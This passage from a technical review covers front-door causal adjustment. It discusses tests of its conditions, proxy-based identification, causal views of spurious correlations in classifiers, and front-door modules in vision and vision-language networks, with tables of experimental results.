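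Bhattacharya and Nabi proposed two tests that use different weights. The "dual" test weights each person by P(M | x, Z) / P(M | X, Z), much like the first correction term in the doubly robust estimator. The researcher then fits two weighted regressions of Y, one on M alone and one on M and Z. If adding Z improves the fit by more than chance would explain, the test rejects the front-door model. The "primal" test does the same with weights from the treatment and outcome models, so it does not need a mediator model.

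As the sample size in simulations grew from 200 to 20,000 people, these tests soon accepted about 95% of valid models and accepted fewer invalid ones. With 5,000 people, the average bias of the effect estimate was 0.04 when a test accepted a valid model and 0.28 when it accepted an invalid one.

Both tests need correct statistical models. Guo and colleagues therefore developed a doubly robust test for discrete mediators and anchors, which works if either the treatment and outcome models or the mediator and anchor models are correct. They compared the three tests on 200 datasets per setting, with some of the models deliberately wrong. The table shows how often each test rejected the front-door model. The "valid model" column is for a diagram in which the anchor affects both X and M, where a good test should reject the front-door model about 5% of the time.

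| Test | People | Valid model | Confounded mediator | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | 500 | 6% | 9% | 52.5% |
| Doubly robust | 2,000 | 7% | 32% | 91.5% |
| Doubly robust | 10,000 | 6.5% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Dual | 500 | 76% | 57% | 86.5% |
| Dual | 10,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Primal | 500 | 31% | 12% | 33% |
| Primal | 10,000 | 14% | 11.5% | 35.5% |

The dual test rejected valid models nearly as often as invalid ones, so its high detection rates are useless here. The doubly robust test kept its false alarm rate near 5%, but it usually missed a confounded mediator unless the sample was very large. With 2,000 people, it missed two out of three. More flexible machine-learning models reduced the false alarms of the primal and dual tests, but also made them less likely to detect violations.

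All three tests assume the conditions hold and look for evidence against them, so a small or noisy study passes easily. In Bhattacharya and Nabi's example from the Framingham Heart Study, X is smoking, M is high blood pressure, Y is coronary heart disease and Z is a history of high blood pressure. The test gave a p-value of 0.5, and the front-door estimate was that smoking raises the risk of heart disease by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.1). But smoking also damages the lining of the arteries and promotes clotting, so its whole effect is unlikely to go through blood pressure. The test may have lacked the power to detect the other routes.

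If the constraint holds, using it can also make the estimate more precise. In simulations by Guo and colleagues, this reduced the variance by a factor of about 1.7 with a binary anchor and about 7 with a continuous one.

### Are convincing applications rare?

The economist Guido Imbens criticised the tar example with Rubin in 1995 and renewed his objection in a 2020 paper, arguing that convincing applications of the front-door criterion are rare. As Bhattacharya and Nabi describe the concern, whatever confounds the treatment and the outcome may well affect the mediator too. For example, if health-conscious people smoke less and have less heart disease, they probably also take better care of their blood pressure.

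One response is to look for settings where chance or a recorded rule largely determines the mediator, as in the studies of shared rides in Chicago and savings in Zanzibar. Glynn and Kashin argue that the conditions don't have to hold exactly for the method to be better than the available alternatives.

These replies show that useful applications exist, but not that they are common. Even the better examples tend to satisfy one condition and fall short on another. A match with another passenger is close to random, but the discount may affect tips directly. In the job-training study, signing up probably has little direct effect on earnings, but diligence influences both attendance and earnings. A mediator that captures the whole effect tends to be close to people's own behaviour, whereas one that varies for reasons unrelated to the outcome tends to be outside their control, so it is difficult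 to find a mediator that does both.

### Using proxies for the mediator's confounder

Researchers can also weaken the requirement that the mediator be unconfounded. Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026), in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding*, allow a hidden variable U to affect X, M and Y, while other hidden variables may still confound X and Y. If someone had measured U, the effect would follow from a version of the front-door formula that averages over it:

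P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m,x′,u P(y | x′, m, u) P(m | x, u) P(x′, u)

Their method instead uses two proxies, W and Z, measured variables that carry information about U. Z is not an anchor here. If U is air pollution, for instance, the proxies might be readings from two independent monitors.

The linear example of a confounded mediator illustrates the idea. Suppose W and Z each equal U plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Regressing M on X and W gives a coefficient of 0.57 on X, still above the true 0.50, because W is only a rough measure of U. The second proxy makes it possible to correct for the noise. Look for coefficients p and q such that the remainder M − pX − qW is uncorrelated with both X and Z. From the covariances in the model, this requires:

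2p + q = 1.2

p + q = 0.7

The solution is p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the true coefficients. Applying the same approach to Y, with M, X and W as predictors, gives 0.4 for the effect of M. The product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which is the correct answer even though U is unmeasured.

In the general method, "bridge functions" take the place of these coefficients. A bridge function reproduces the relationship between U and the outcome by using a proxy instead. For example, the researcher looks for a function h that satisfies

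P(y | z, x, m) = Σ_w h(y, x, m, w) P(w | z, x, m)

for every value of z. If the variables take only a few values, this is a set of linear equations. Every term except h comes from observed data, so U never has to appear.

The method drops one assumption but requires several others. The paper gives three sets of conditions, each sufficient to identify the effect. All three require the two proxies to be independent given U, and in some versions also given X and M. They also restrict how the proxies may relate to the treatment, mediator and outcome. In one version, W may affect Y but must have no link to X or M except through U, while Z may be linked to X but not directly to M or Y. The proxies must also vary enough with U to distinguish its effects, a condition called completeness. A proxy with two values, for instance, cannot distinguish all the values of a confounder with three. Completeness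 cannot be tested with data because U is unobserved. Two of the three versions also assume that the bridge equations have solutions.

Some violations would be easy to overlook. For example, if both pollution monitors react to humidity, their errors will be correlated. In the linear example, a covariance of 0.5 between the errors changes the second equation to p + 1.5q = 0.7, and the estimated effect of X on M rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

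## Stating a classifier's spurious correlation as a causal problem

For a classifier, X is the input, such as a photograph, and Y is the label. A network that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them seems to make the same mistake as a researcher who attributes a gene's effect to smoking. But the effect of the background can mean either its effect on the label, in the process that produced the data, or its effect on the network's output. Hidden confounders make only the effect on the label hard to estimate.

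### Effects on the label and effects on the output

If a network labels a photograph of a duck on a lake "waterbird", but labels it "landbird" when we replace the lake with a forest, the background caused the change, even though it has no effect on the bird's species. Confounding can't explain the change, because we set the network's input ourselves.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use separate variables for an object's real features and the values given to the algorithm. These input values cause the output, regardless of how the real features affect one another. So one can find the effect of setting some inputs without a causal diagram of the world, by fixing those inputs and averaging the model's output over the usual joint distribution of the others.

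Observing an input's value can give a different answer from setting it. In an example from the same paper, a model has two binary inputs and outputs the first. The inputs are always equal in the data, and each value occurs half the time. The average output is 1 when the second input is observed to be 1, but setting that input to 1 leaves the average at 0.5 because the model doesn't use it. An explanation method that relies on the observed averages would give the second input half the credit for the prediction.

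Editing a model's inputs shows which features it uses, but those features may not affect the outcome in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, although ice cream sales don't cause drownings. They prove that such edits identify the direct causes of the outcome Y if the model has learned P(y | x) exactly, its inputs include no effects of Y, every relevant variable is observed, and the data have exactly the independences that the causal diagram implies. If some causes are hidden, the edits can also flag features that are not causes.

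Front-door methods for classifiers target the effect on the label.

### Which distribution should a classifier learn?

As long as new data come from the same distribution as the training data, choosing the label with the highest P(y | x) gives the fewest errors, whether or not the association between X and Y is causal. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, note that the number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although adding storks would not change the birth rates. Similarly, a lake is good evidence of a duck as long as the two usually appear together.

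In the smoking example from the first section, P(y | x) is 50% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers, while P(y | do(x)) is 42.5% and 27.5%. Suppose we use these figures to predict cancer in new populations where the confounding is different. Half the people still carry the gene and half still smoke, but carriers make up a different share of the smokers.

| Carriers' share of smokers | Cancer rate, smokers | Cancer rate, non-smokers | Error of the old P(y \| x) | Error of P(y \| do(x)) |
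|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (as before) | 50% | 20% | 0 points | 7.5 points |
| 70% | 47.5% | 22.5% | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 7.5 points | 0 points |
| 20% | 35% | 35% | 15 points | 7.5 points |

The old association, P(y | x), predicts better than P(y | do(x)) until the carriers' share falls below 65%. The advantage of P(y | do(x)) is its smaller worst-case error, which is at most 12.5 points across all possible shares, compared with 20 for the old P(y | x).

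This guarantee depends on the gene staying equally common. If 80% of the population carried it, the cancer rate under do(smoke) would be 50% instead of 42.5%. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of change, in which the distribution of U differs between environments. In its simulation, Y rises with X within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a downward-sloping line. Three methods designed for out-of-distribution data behaved similarly. Adding a measured proxy for the confounder improved the predictions, and the researchers argue that models need to learn relationships specific to each environment as well as invariant ones.

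In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt examined 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting diabetes or income. In every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models restricted to causes of the target, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Adding effects of the target to its causes also improved accuracy on new domains. These results suggest that non-causal associations are often stable enough to be useful. They are only indirect evidence of how often confounding changes enough to matter, because a model restricted to causal features does not estimate P(y | do(x)) if hidden confounders remain.

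Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that those datasets hardly test the theory. In three tasks with large gaps, they found that many supposedly causal features had changed their relationship with the target, perhaps because of unmeasured confounders, while many non-causal features had barely changed theirs. In their simulation, a model with only the causal feature did worse when the other features kept their relationship with the target and better when that relationship reversed. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports a similar result for simulated lung cancer data. A model that used smoking, diet and lung volume predicted slightly better in a second observational study, but a model without lung volume predicted better in a randomised trial.

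P(y | do(x)) is therefore worth having when someone expects the confounding to change a lot. Otherwise it probably costs accuracy.

### Three propositions about labelled images

*Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) is the most explicit attempt to derive a classifier from this idea. In its diagram, the arrow X → Y represents a person looking at an image X and giving it a label Y. A hidden concept U, such as the features that make something a waterbird, affects both the image and the label. Nuisance factors such as the background affect only the image.

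Transportability is the question of whether a quantity learned in one domain also holds in another. To represent a change of domain, the diagram has an extra node S with an arrow into X. Images may arise differently in the new domain, but the labelling process and the distribution of U stay the same. Three propositions follow:

1. **The association does not carry over.** X is a collider on the path S → X ← U → Y, so conditioning on the image opens the path and P(y | x) can differ between domains. The proposition asserts that it does differ, which is slightly too strong, since an open path only allows a difference.
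2. **The effect carries over.** An intervention on X removes the arrow from S, so P(y | do(x)) is the same in both domains.
3. **Images and labels alone do not identify the effect.** The diagram contains the bow pattern.

The best predictor in the new domain would be that domain's own P(y | x). Mao and colleagues use P(y | do(x)) as a substitute because it is invariant across domains.

### Splitting the image into two parts

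To get around the third proposition, Mao and colleagues assume that each image consists of causal factors Z and spurious factors W. The labeller uses Z, which might be the bird's shape. W contains lower-level signals, such as patches of blue or feather texture. Z is a function of W, and W affects the label Y only through Z, but hidden causes U affect both W and Y. The resulting graph, W → Z → Y and W ← U → Y, is the tar diagram with W in place of smoking and Z in place of tar.

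They acknowledge that this makes "strong claims about the generative process". For example, W has to contain everything that determines the bird's shape, so it can't be just the background.

Nobody has measured Z and W separately, so neural networks have to do the work of separating them. One network turns an image into a representation M, a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network predicts the label from M and another image x′. The theorem needs two assumptions about them:

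- **Sufficient representation:** images with different causal factors always have different representations.
- **Selective prediction:** if m represents the image (z, w) and the other image is x′ = (z′, w′), the second network outputs P(y | z, w′). It must use only the causal factors of the first image and only the spurious factors of the second.

The theorem then gives a formula with the same form as front-door adjustment, where P̂ marks the networks' outputs:

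P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P̂(m | x) Σ_x′ P̂(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The proof goes as follows:

1. Splitting the image turns P(y | do(x)) into P(y | do(z), do(w)).
2. W affects the label only through Z, so Rule 3 of the do-calculus removes do(w) and leaves P(y | do(z)).
3. W blocks the back-door path Z ← W ← U → Y, so back-door adjustment gives Σ_w′ P(y | z, w′) P(w′).
4. Summing over whole images x′ = (z′, w′) instead of w′ changes nothing, because z′ doesn't appear in P(y | z, w′).
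5. The two assumptions about the networks allow P̂(y | m, x′) to replace P(y | z, w′). This holds for every m that the first network might produce from x, so averaging over m gives the theorem.

The causal argument is complete after the third step, and the rest depends on the networks behaving as assumed. Sufficient representation is fairly plausible, since a network trained to reconstruct images has to retain most of what is in them. Selective prediction is much harder to justify, and it cannot be checked directly without separate measurements of Z and W. If W fully determines Z, many combinations (z, w′) also never occur. A later section covers this positivity problem.

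Mao and colleagues point out the resemblance to the front-door formula in a footnote, but add that M is not exactly a mediator, because it stands in for both the image and its causal factors.

### The training algorithm

The second network receives x′ as a collection of small patches, which preserve colour and texture but destroy the overall shape. Except in the coloured-digit experiment, the patches pass through three random convolution layers. The network then combines the result with M and passes it through two fully connected layers. The reasoning is that if the network can get the background from the patches, it does not also need to get it from M.

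Training and prediction take three steps:

1. Obtain M for each training image from a pretrained network, or from an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images.
2. Pair each training image with a random x′ from the same category, and train the second network to predict the label from m and x′.
3. To classify a new image, sample 10 representations, pair each with 256 training images drawn from all categories, average the predictions and choose the most probable label.

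The third step draws x′ from all images, as the formula requires, but the second step does not. In the front-door formula, P(y | m, x′) describes cases in which m and x′ belong to the same image. The paper's text describes training this way, but its algorithm draws x′ from the same category instead.

This matters for the argument about backgrounds. If m and x′ come from the same photograph, the lake in x′ makes any trace of the lake in m redundant. If x′ is a different photograph of a waterbird, the lake in m is further evidence about the label. With enough capacity and data, a network trained on such pairs would learn

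P̂(y | m, x′) ∝ P(y) P(m | y) P(x′ | y)

P(m | y) still depends on the background of the original image, and averaging over x′ does not remove this dependence. A small network may not learn this function, but in that case any benefit comes from the network's design, not from the theorem.

### Results on digits, birds and drawings

Mao and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and several alternatives. Representation self-challenging (RSC) penalises the features a model relies on most. GenInt trains a model on generated images that simulate interventions. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), aims to learn features for which the same classifier is best in several training environments. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on waterbirds, minimises the loss on the worst group and requires a group label for each training image.

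The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds and on waterbirds. The out-of-distribution figures for waterbirds are worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Digits, in-distribution | Digits, out-of-distribution | Waterbirds, in-distribution | Waterbirds, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.5% | 8.3% | 97.3% | 52.0% |
| RSC | 96.6% | 20.6% | 95.6% | 49.7% |
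| IRM | 87.3% | 18.5% | – | – |
| GenInt | 58.5% | 29.6% | – | – |
| Group DRO | – | – | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Mao and colleagues, single pass | 97.4% | 38.8% | 96.8% | 71.6% |
| Mao and colleagues, full method | 82.9% | 51.4% | 96.8% | 77.9% |

The full method did best out-of-distribution on both datasets, and on waterbirds it slightly beat Group DRO without using group labels. The single-pass version, which uses one representation and one x′ without averaging, achieved 19.6 of the 25.9 points gained on waterbirds and 30.5 of the 43.1 on digits, so most of the improvement comes from the two-part network and its training. Averaging adds the rest, but on digits it also lowers in-distribution accuracy by 14.5 points. Some of its benefit may come simply from smoothing out the noise that one random image adds.

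The more realistic tests use networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the same 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-Rendition contains art, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of them. Across six pretrained representations and both datasets, the full method beat ordinary training in all 12 comparisons. The gains were 5.3 to 8.5 points for the three representations trained with labels, but only 0.4 to 2.1 for the three trained without them. RSC beat the full method in two of the ImageNet-Rendition comparisons.

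For the representations trained without labels, the single-pass version was always worse than ordinary training, so averaging was necessary there. These accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because the datasets have no separate test split and the researchers reported the best validation accuracy.

### Does the image cause the label?

The derivation depends on the arrow from image to label, and researchers disagree about its direction. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that someone who writes a 7 first intends to write a 7, so the label causes the image. They call inferring a cause from its effect anticausal prediction. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue in which a fictional student takes the opposite view, that classifiers predict the labels people give after looking at the pixels. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023),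 in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, also treat the pixels as the cause of the annotator's decision.

Whether the label is a cause or an effect of the image depends on the dataset. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) gives an example of each. The label for a photograph of a skin lesion is a cause of the image if it comes from a biopsy, and an effect if someone produces it by inspecting the image.

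When the label causes the image, P(y | do(x)) equals P(y), because altering a photograph of a lesion doesn't change the disease. A perfect estimate of P(y | do(x)) would then give the same prediction for every image and be useless for classification. The waterbirds dataset arguably has this structure, since each bird had its species before anyone pasted its picture onto a background. If so, the good results on waterbirds can't come from estimating P(y | do(x)) accurately.

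In the anticausal case, P(x | y) is stable, and *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* recommends combining it with the new P(y) using Bayes' theorem. Suppose a certain shape is four times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. A bird with that shape has an 80% probability of being a waterbird if the two kinds are equally common, but only 31% if waterbirds make up a tenth of all birds. A classifier would still have to ignore the background, since P(background | y) does change.

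Mao and colleagues face a different problem in the opposite case, where the labeller sees only the image. The concept U can then affect the label only through X, so the arrow U → Y disappears, there is no confounding, and P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)). A second student in the dialogue concludes that ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding if annotators apply nearly deterministic rules that are the same everywhere.

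*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* notes that even when P(y | x) is stable, learning from limited data can favour simple functions that fit well only where the training inputs are common. A network might therefore still rely on the background, because waterbirds on land are rare in training and it can do well on average while getting them wrong. Removing confounding would not help, but more photographs of waterbirds on land might.

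### Correlations that come from selection

A spurious correlation can also arise without a common cause if the way people collect data favours certain combinations. The biopsy dataset is an example, because doctors take biopsies only in some cases.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) uses selection to construct a version of the coloured digits. Each digit gets a random colour, and the chance of keeping the image depends on whether the colour matches the label, so there is no confounder to adjust for. This selection leaves P(y | x) unchanged if the shape of the digit completely determines the label, but changes it if the labels are noisy. For example, suppose 75% of digits with a certain shape have label 1, and consider those with the colour that matches label 1. If the dataset keeps 90% of matching images and 10% of the others, 96% of the kept digits with this shape and colour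 will have label 1. If it keeps 10% of matching images and 90% of the others, only 25% will.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the right remedy depends on which of these structures produced the data. They want predictions that would stay the same if someone changed an irrelevant attribute, such as the sentiment of a review when the task is to identify the type of product. Such predictions must satisfy one of two conditions:

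- If the input causes the label and a confounder links the label to the attribute, the predictions must be independent of the attribute overall.
- If the label causes the input, they must be independent of the attribute among cases with the same label. The same condition applies if the input causes the label and the link comes only from selection, provided the association is purely spurious.

To test this, they trained the language model BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. One task was to predict from a review whether the product was clothing, so the label caused the text. The penalty that matched this causal direction made the model less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, while the other penalty made it more sensitive. Another task where the label caused the text was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "not"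 were a misleading clue. The matching penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, and the other gave no improvement.

A model can satisfy the right condition and still make predictions that depend on the attribute. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that these independences imply nothing about how close a model is to being invariant.

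## Building front-door adjustment into vision and vision-language networks

Mao and colleagues' method averages 2,560 predictions to classify one image. Most other front-door networks average features instead and then make a single prediction. This requires much less computation, but the result can be very different from that of the front-door formula.

### Deconfounded image captioning

Image captioners often repeat patterns from their training data, and may describe a woman on a snowboard as a man or a green apple as red. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (Yang, Zhang and Cai, 2020) attributes these errors to the data used to pre-train the network's object recogniser. Pre-training gives all apples similar features, and most apples in the training captions are red, so the captioner learns to write "red" whenever it detects an apple.

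In their diagram, X is the image features, Y is the caption and U is the pre-training dataset. U is unobserved because people usually keep the pre-trained network and discard the data. Strictly speaking, one fixed dataset can't be a confounder, since a common cause creates a correlation only if it varies from case to case. In the formulas, U is instead a visual concept from the dataset, such as an apple.

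As the mediator, the researchers chose common-sense facts from the ConceptNet database, such as that cars are found on roads. They rejected the image regions that an attention layer selects because those cover only the concepts in the current image. The captioner retrieves facts related to the image from a set of 9,590 and uses them to write the caption, although it also receives the image features directly. For a green apple, it might retrieve the facts that apples are red and that grass is green, and take the word "green" from the second. The researchers selected the facts using frequent caption words, which makes those words a common cause of M and Y. Since the words are known, back-door adjustment can control for them.

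The main measure was CIDEr-D, which scores how closely a caption matches the ones people wrote for the same image. The original captioner scored 125.3. Adding the facts raised this to 126.5, averaging over features from other training images raised it to 127.6, and adjusting for the caption words raised it to 128.2. So about 40% of the improvement came from the added facts, before any adjustment. The full system also chose the right gender word 90% of the time, up from 81%.

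### Attention as the mediator

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks*, dropped the database and went back to attention. An attention layer computes a weighted average of feature vectors. Each vector v_i has a key k_i, which the layer compares with a query q. In captioning, the vectors describe regions of the image, and the query might represent the words written so far. The weight on region i is

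α_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j)

and the output is Σ_i α_i v_i. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so Yang and colleagues interpret them as the probabilities P(m | x), where m is the selected region.

The training data have no labels showing which image regions matter. The network learns its attention weights only from whether its final output is right, so the weights can reflect spurious correlations. If many training captions mention a person riding a horse, the network may learn to infer "riding" from the person and the horse. It will then make a mistake when the person is driving a horse-drawn carriage. The confounder in this example is the common knowledge that people ride horses, which affects both the pictures in the dataset and their captions.

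Causal Attention uses two attention layers, one for each sum in the front-door formula:

1. In-sample attention is the ordinary kind. It averages over the regions of the current image, with weights P(m | x), to give a vector m̂.
2. Cross-sample attention averages over a dictionary that represents the whole training set, to give a vector x̂. To build the dictionary, the K-means algorithm groups the features of all the training images into clusters, usually 500, and the centre of each cluster becomes an entry. Training then adjusts the entries.
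3. The network joins m̂ and x̂ end to end and makes its prediction from the combined vector.

In a network with many attention layers, the two vectors pass through the layers in parallel and join just before the final prediction. Each layer applies the same parameters to both vectors, which keeps them in the same feature space.

The second layer is meant to separate things that usually occur together. Most people with snowboards in the training captions are men, so a captioner can write "man" after detecting only the snowboard. Combining the region that shows the person with bicycles, mirrors and brushes from other images should make the snowboard a less reliable clue, so the captioner has to use the person's appearance.

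### Replacing many predictions with one

The front-door formula averages predictions over every pair of m and x′. With 36 image regions and 500 dictionary entries, that would take 18,000 predictions per image. Both systems avoid computing them all by using an approximation called the normalised weighted geometric mean.

The network gives each possible answer y a score g_y, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

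P(y | m, x′) = exp(g_y(m, x′)) / Σ_k exp(g_k(m, x′))

The approximation replaces the average of these probabilities as follows:

1. Use a weighted geometric mean instead of the ordinary weighted average. This means raising each probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results.
2. Rescale the geometric means so that they add up to 1 across the possible answers. The softmax denominators contribute the same factor to every answer, so they cancel. What remains is the softmax of the average logits.
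3. Replace the average logits with the logits of the average features, g(m̂, x̂).

The result is

P(y | do(x)) ≈ softmax[g(m̂, x̂)]

which takes only one prediction.

The second step is exact. The third is exact if g is linear, because averaging the outputs of a linear function gives the same result as applying the function to the average input. In practice g is often nonlinear. For example, it includes a recurrent or gated layer in the captioning system of Yang, Zhang and Cai, who acknowledge this and point out that the captions improved anyway.

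The first step is exact only if every pair of m and x′ gives the same probabilities or the differences happen to cancel out. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally weighted pairs, whose logits for "yes" are −2 and 4. Their probabilities are 0.12 and 0.98, which average to 0.55. The average logit is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

The approximation can also change the answer. If three-quarters of the weight is on a logit of −1 and the rest on a logit of 7, the average probability of "yes" is 0.45. The average logit is again 1, so the approximation gives 0.73. When all the logits have the same sign but differ in size, the approximation is always overconfident.

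The error tends to be large when there is a lot of confounding to remove. The inner average is exact if x′ makes no difference to the prediction once m is fixed, but then there is no confounding. In Pearl's smoking table, x′ makes a big difference. Among people with tar, the cancer rate is 85% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers. The front-door formula averages these rates to 45%, but averaging their logits gives 35%. Using average logits for the whole formula gives a cancer rate of 36.0% under do(smoke) and 49.2% under do(not smoke), so the estimated effect of smoking is −13.2 percentage points, about three times the correct −4.5.

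A network trained with the approximation may adapt to it and make better predictions than this example suggests. But then the softmax of g(m, x′) no longer has to equal P(y | m, x′), so the derivation doesn't apply.

### Why the dictionary weights depend on the input

The front-door formula weights each x′ by P(x′), which does not depend on the input. If cross-sample attention used these weights, x̂ would be the same vector for every image. With a linear g, the inner sum would then only add the same constants to every image's logits, which an ordinary bias term already does.

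Yang and colleagues mention the fixed-vector problem in their supplement and avoid it by computing a query from the current input, so the weights on the dictionary entries vary with the image. They describe this as a way to increase the network's representational power. The earlier captioning system similarly makes the weights depend on the words written so far.

But attention weighting replaces P(x′) with something like P(x′ | x). If all the weight goes to entries identical to the current input, the formula reduces to P(y | x), the association the method was supposed to replace. In practice the weights are usually more spread out, but the training objective is only to predict the training labels, so it doesn't keep the weights from approaching this extreme.

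### The 2021 results

Yang and colleagues added Causal Attention to several models that were standard at the time, including LXMERT and a captioner based on the Transformer, a network made of stacked attention layers. LXMERT learned from 180,000 images and 9.18 million image-sentence pairs. Pre-training the version with Causal Attention took ten days on four consumer graphics cards, so these models are very small by current standards.

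| Model and test | Original | With Causal Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, captioning score (CIDEr-D) | 128.5 | 131.7 |
| Transformer, captions that mention an absent object | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Transformer, accuracy of gender words | 82% | 92% |
| Transformer, accuracy of action words | 55% | 64% |
| LXMERT, questions about images (VQA2.0) | 72.18% | 73.04% |
| LXMERT, VQA2.0 questions with numerical answers | 52.63% | 55.48% |

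The 72.18% comes from rerunning LXMERT's released code. The original LXMERT paper reported 72.54%, which would reduce the gain on VQA2.0 from 0.86 points to 0.50. The larger gain on numerical questions suggests that attention improved, since counting objects requires attending to all of them. The gender result is the most relevant to spurious correlations, but all of these tests are in-distribution, and a later section discusses what such gains can show.

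The researchers also tested which parts of the design mattered, using local validation data:

| Version | Captioning score (CIDEr-D) | VQA2.0, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 128.5 | 69.52% |
| Randomly initialised dictionary | 129.8 | 69.81% |
| Separate parameters for the two streams | 130.6 | 70.05% |
| Dictionary of 100 clusters | 131.1 | 70.12% |
| Dictionary of 500 clusters | 131.7 | 70.40% |

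A randomly initialised dictionary contains no information about other images when training starts, yet it produced 1.3 of the 3.2 points gained in captioning and a third of the gain on VQA2.0. Its entries may have come to resemble image features during training, or the dictionary may have given the network more parameters, which would help without any causal adjustment. Initialising the dictionary from real clusters added another 1.9 points in captioning, which fits the causal explanation but could also mean that training works better from a sensible starting point.

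### Using gradients instead of a dictionary

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, worried that a network might learn to ignore the features of other images if it received them only as an extra input. Their method instead lets other images influence the network through training.

They split an image classifier into early layers, whose output is the mediator m, and later layers, which predict the label. The early layers always produce the same m from the same image, so P(m | x) is 1 for that value and the outer sum disappears. (This determinism violates positivity, a problem discussed in a later section.) They represent P(y | m, x′) with the prediction the later layers would make from m after one training step on x′.

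Averaging this over the whole training set would be too slow, so they use a first-order approximation, which replaces many separate steps with one step along the average gradient. The procedure is:

1. Group the training images of each class into clusters. Three per class were enough.
2. Sample images from every cluster, in proportion to its size, and compute their average gradient.
3. Temporarily update the later layers with this gradient.
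4. Measure the loss of the updated network on the current images, and train the real network to reduce it.

The procedure resembles MAML, an older algorithm that also trains a network through temporary updates so it can adapt quickly to new tasks. Li and colleagues argue that their derivation explains why MAML works.

They tested the method on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained the classifier on three of these styles, then measured how accurately it recognised objects in the fourth. Average accuracy rose from 82.1% to 85.3%, while MAML scored 81.4%. Most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. Accuracy on photographs fell slightly.

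This is an out-of-distribution test, so it is better evidence of generalisation than the captioning scores. It gives less support to the causal explanation. A training step shows how learning from x′ would change the prediction for another image, but this need not equal P(y | m, x′). RSC, one of Mao and colleagues' comparison methods, reached 85.2% on the same benchmark without front-door adjustment.

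### Video, navigation and segmentation

Later systems mostly kept the two averages from Causal Attention but changed the mediator, the source of the other samples, or where in the network the adjustment happens. They often added back-door adjustment for confounders that the designers could list.

Liu, Li and Lin (2022), in *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering*, built a system that answers questions about videos, such as whether an accident would have happened if a motorbike had not crossed the road. The system uses front-door adjustment for the video and back-door adjustment for the question. On a set of traffic videos, it answered 38.58% of questions correctly, compared with 37.05% for the best earlier system. Without the front-door module, its accuracy was 37.68%. Removing either module alone lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points, and removing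 both lowered it by 1.16, so their contributions overlap.

*Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) applied front-door adjustment to an agent that follows written directions through buildings. Wang, He and colleagues criticised earlier methods for adjusting only the final softmax, which could leave biased features in earlier layers, so their agent adjusts the features themselves. It adds m̂ and x̂ for the images, the instructions and the agent's past decisions, and a learned gate mixes the sum with the original features.

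This avoids the softmax approximation when the agent adds the vectors. But the adjusted features then pass through nonlinear layers and a softmax, so the output is still not the average prediction that the front-door formula requires. In buildings not in the training data, the agent reached its destination 75.27% of the time without either adjustment, 76.50% with front-door adjustment alone and 77.82% with both.

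In *Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) study first-person video. Given a description such as "knife used to cut carrot", their system has to outline the right knife in each frame. They treat fast camera movement and hands that block the view as unobserved confounders. Because these confounders could also distort a mediator based on ordinary visual features, the system uses depth estimates to choose which visual features to attend to.

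The full system raised the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 59.9% to 64.0% of the area the two cover together. The depth-guided mediator alone reached 63.3%.

For the inner sum, the system averages over the last five frames instead of a dictionary. The researchers justify this by assuming that the distribution of frames stays roughly the same over a short period. However, the inner sum should cover the whole population, and five consecutive frames usually show the same room, person and lighting. Adding the frame average lowered the overlap from 63.3% to 63.1%, although it made the system better at ignoring objects not involved in the action. So the improvement in the outlines came from the depth information and the separate back-door adjustment of the text, not from the inner sum.

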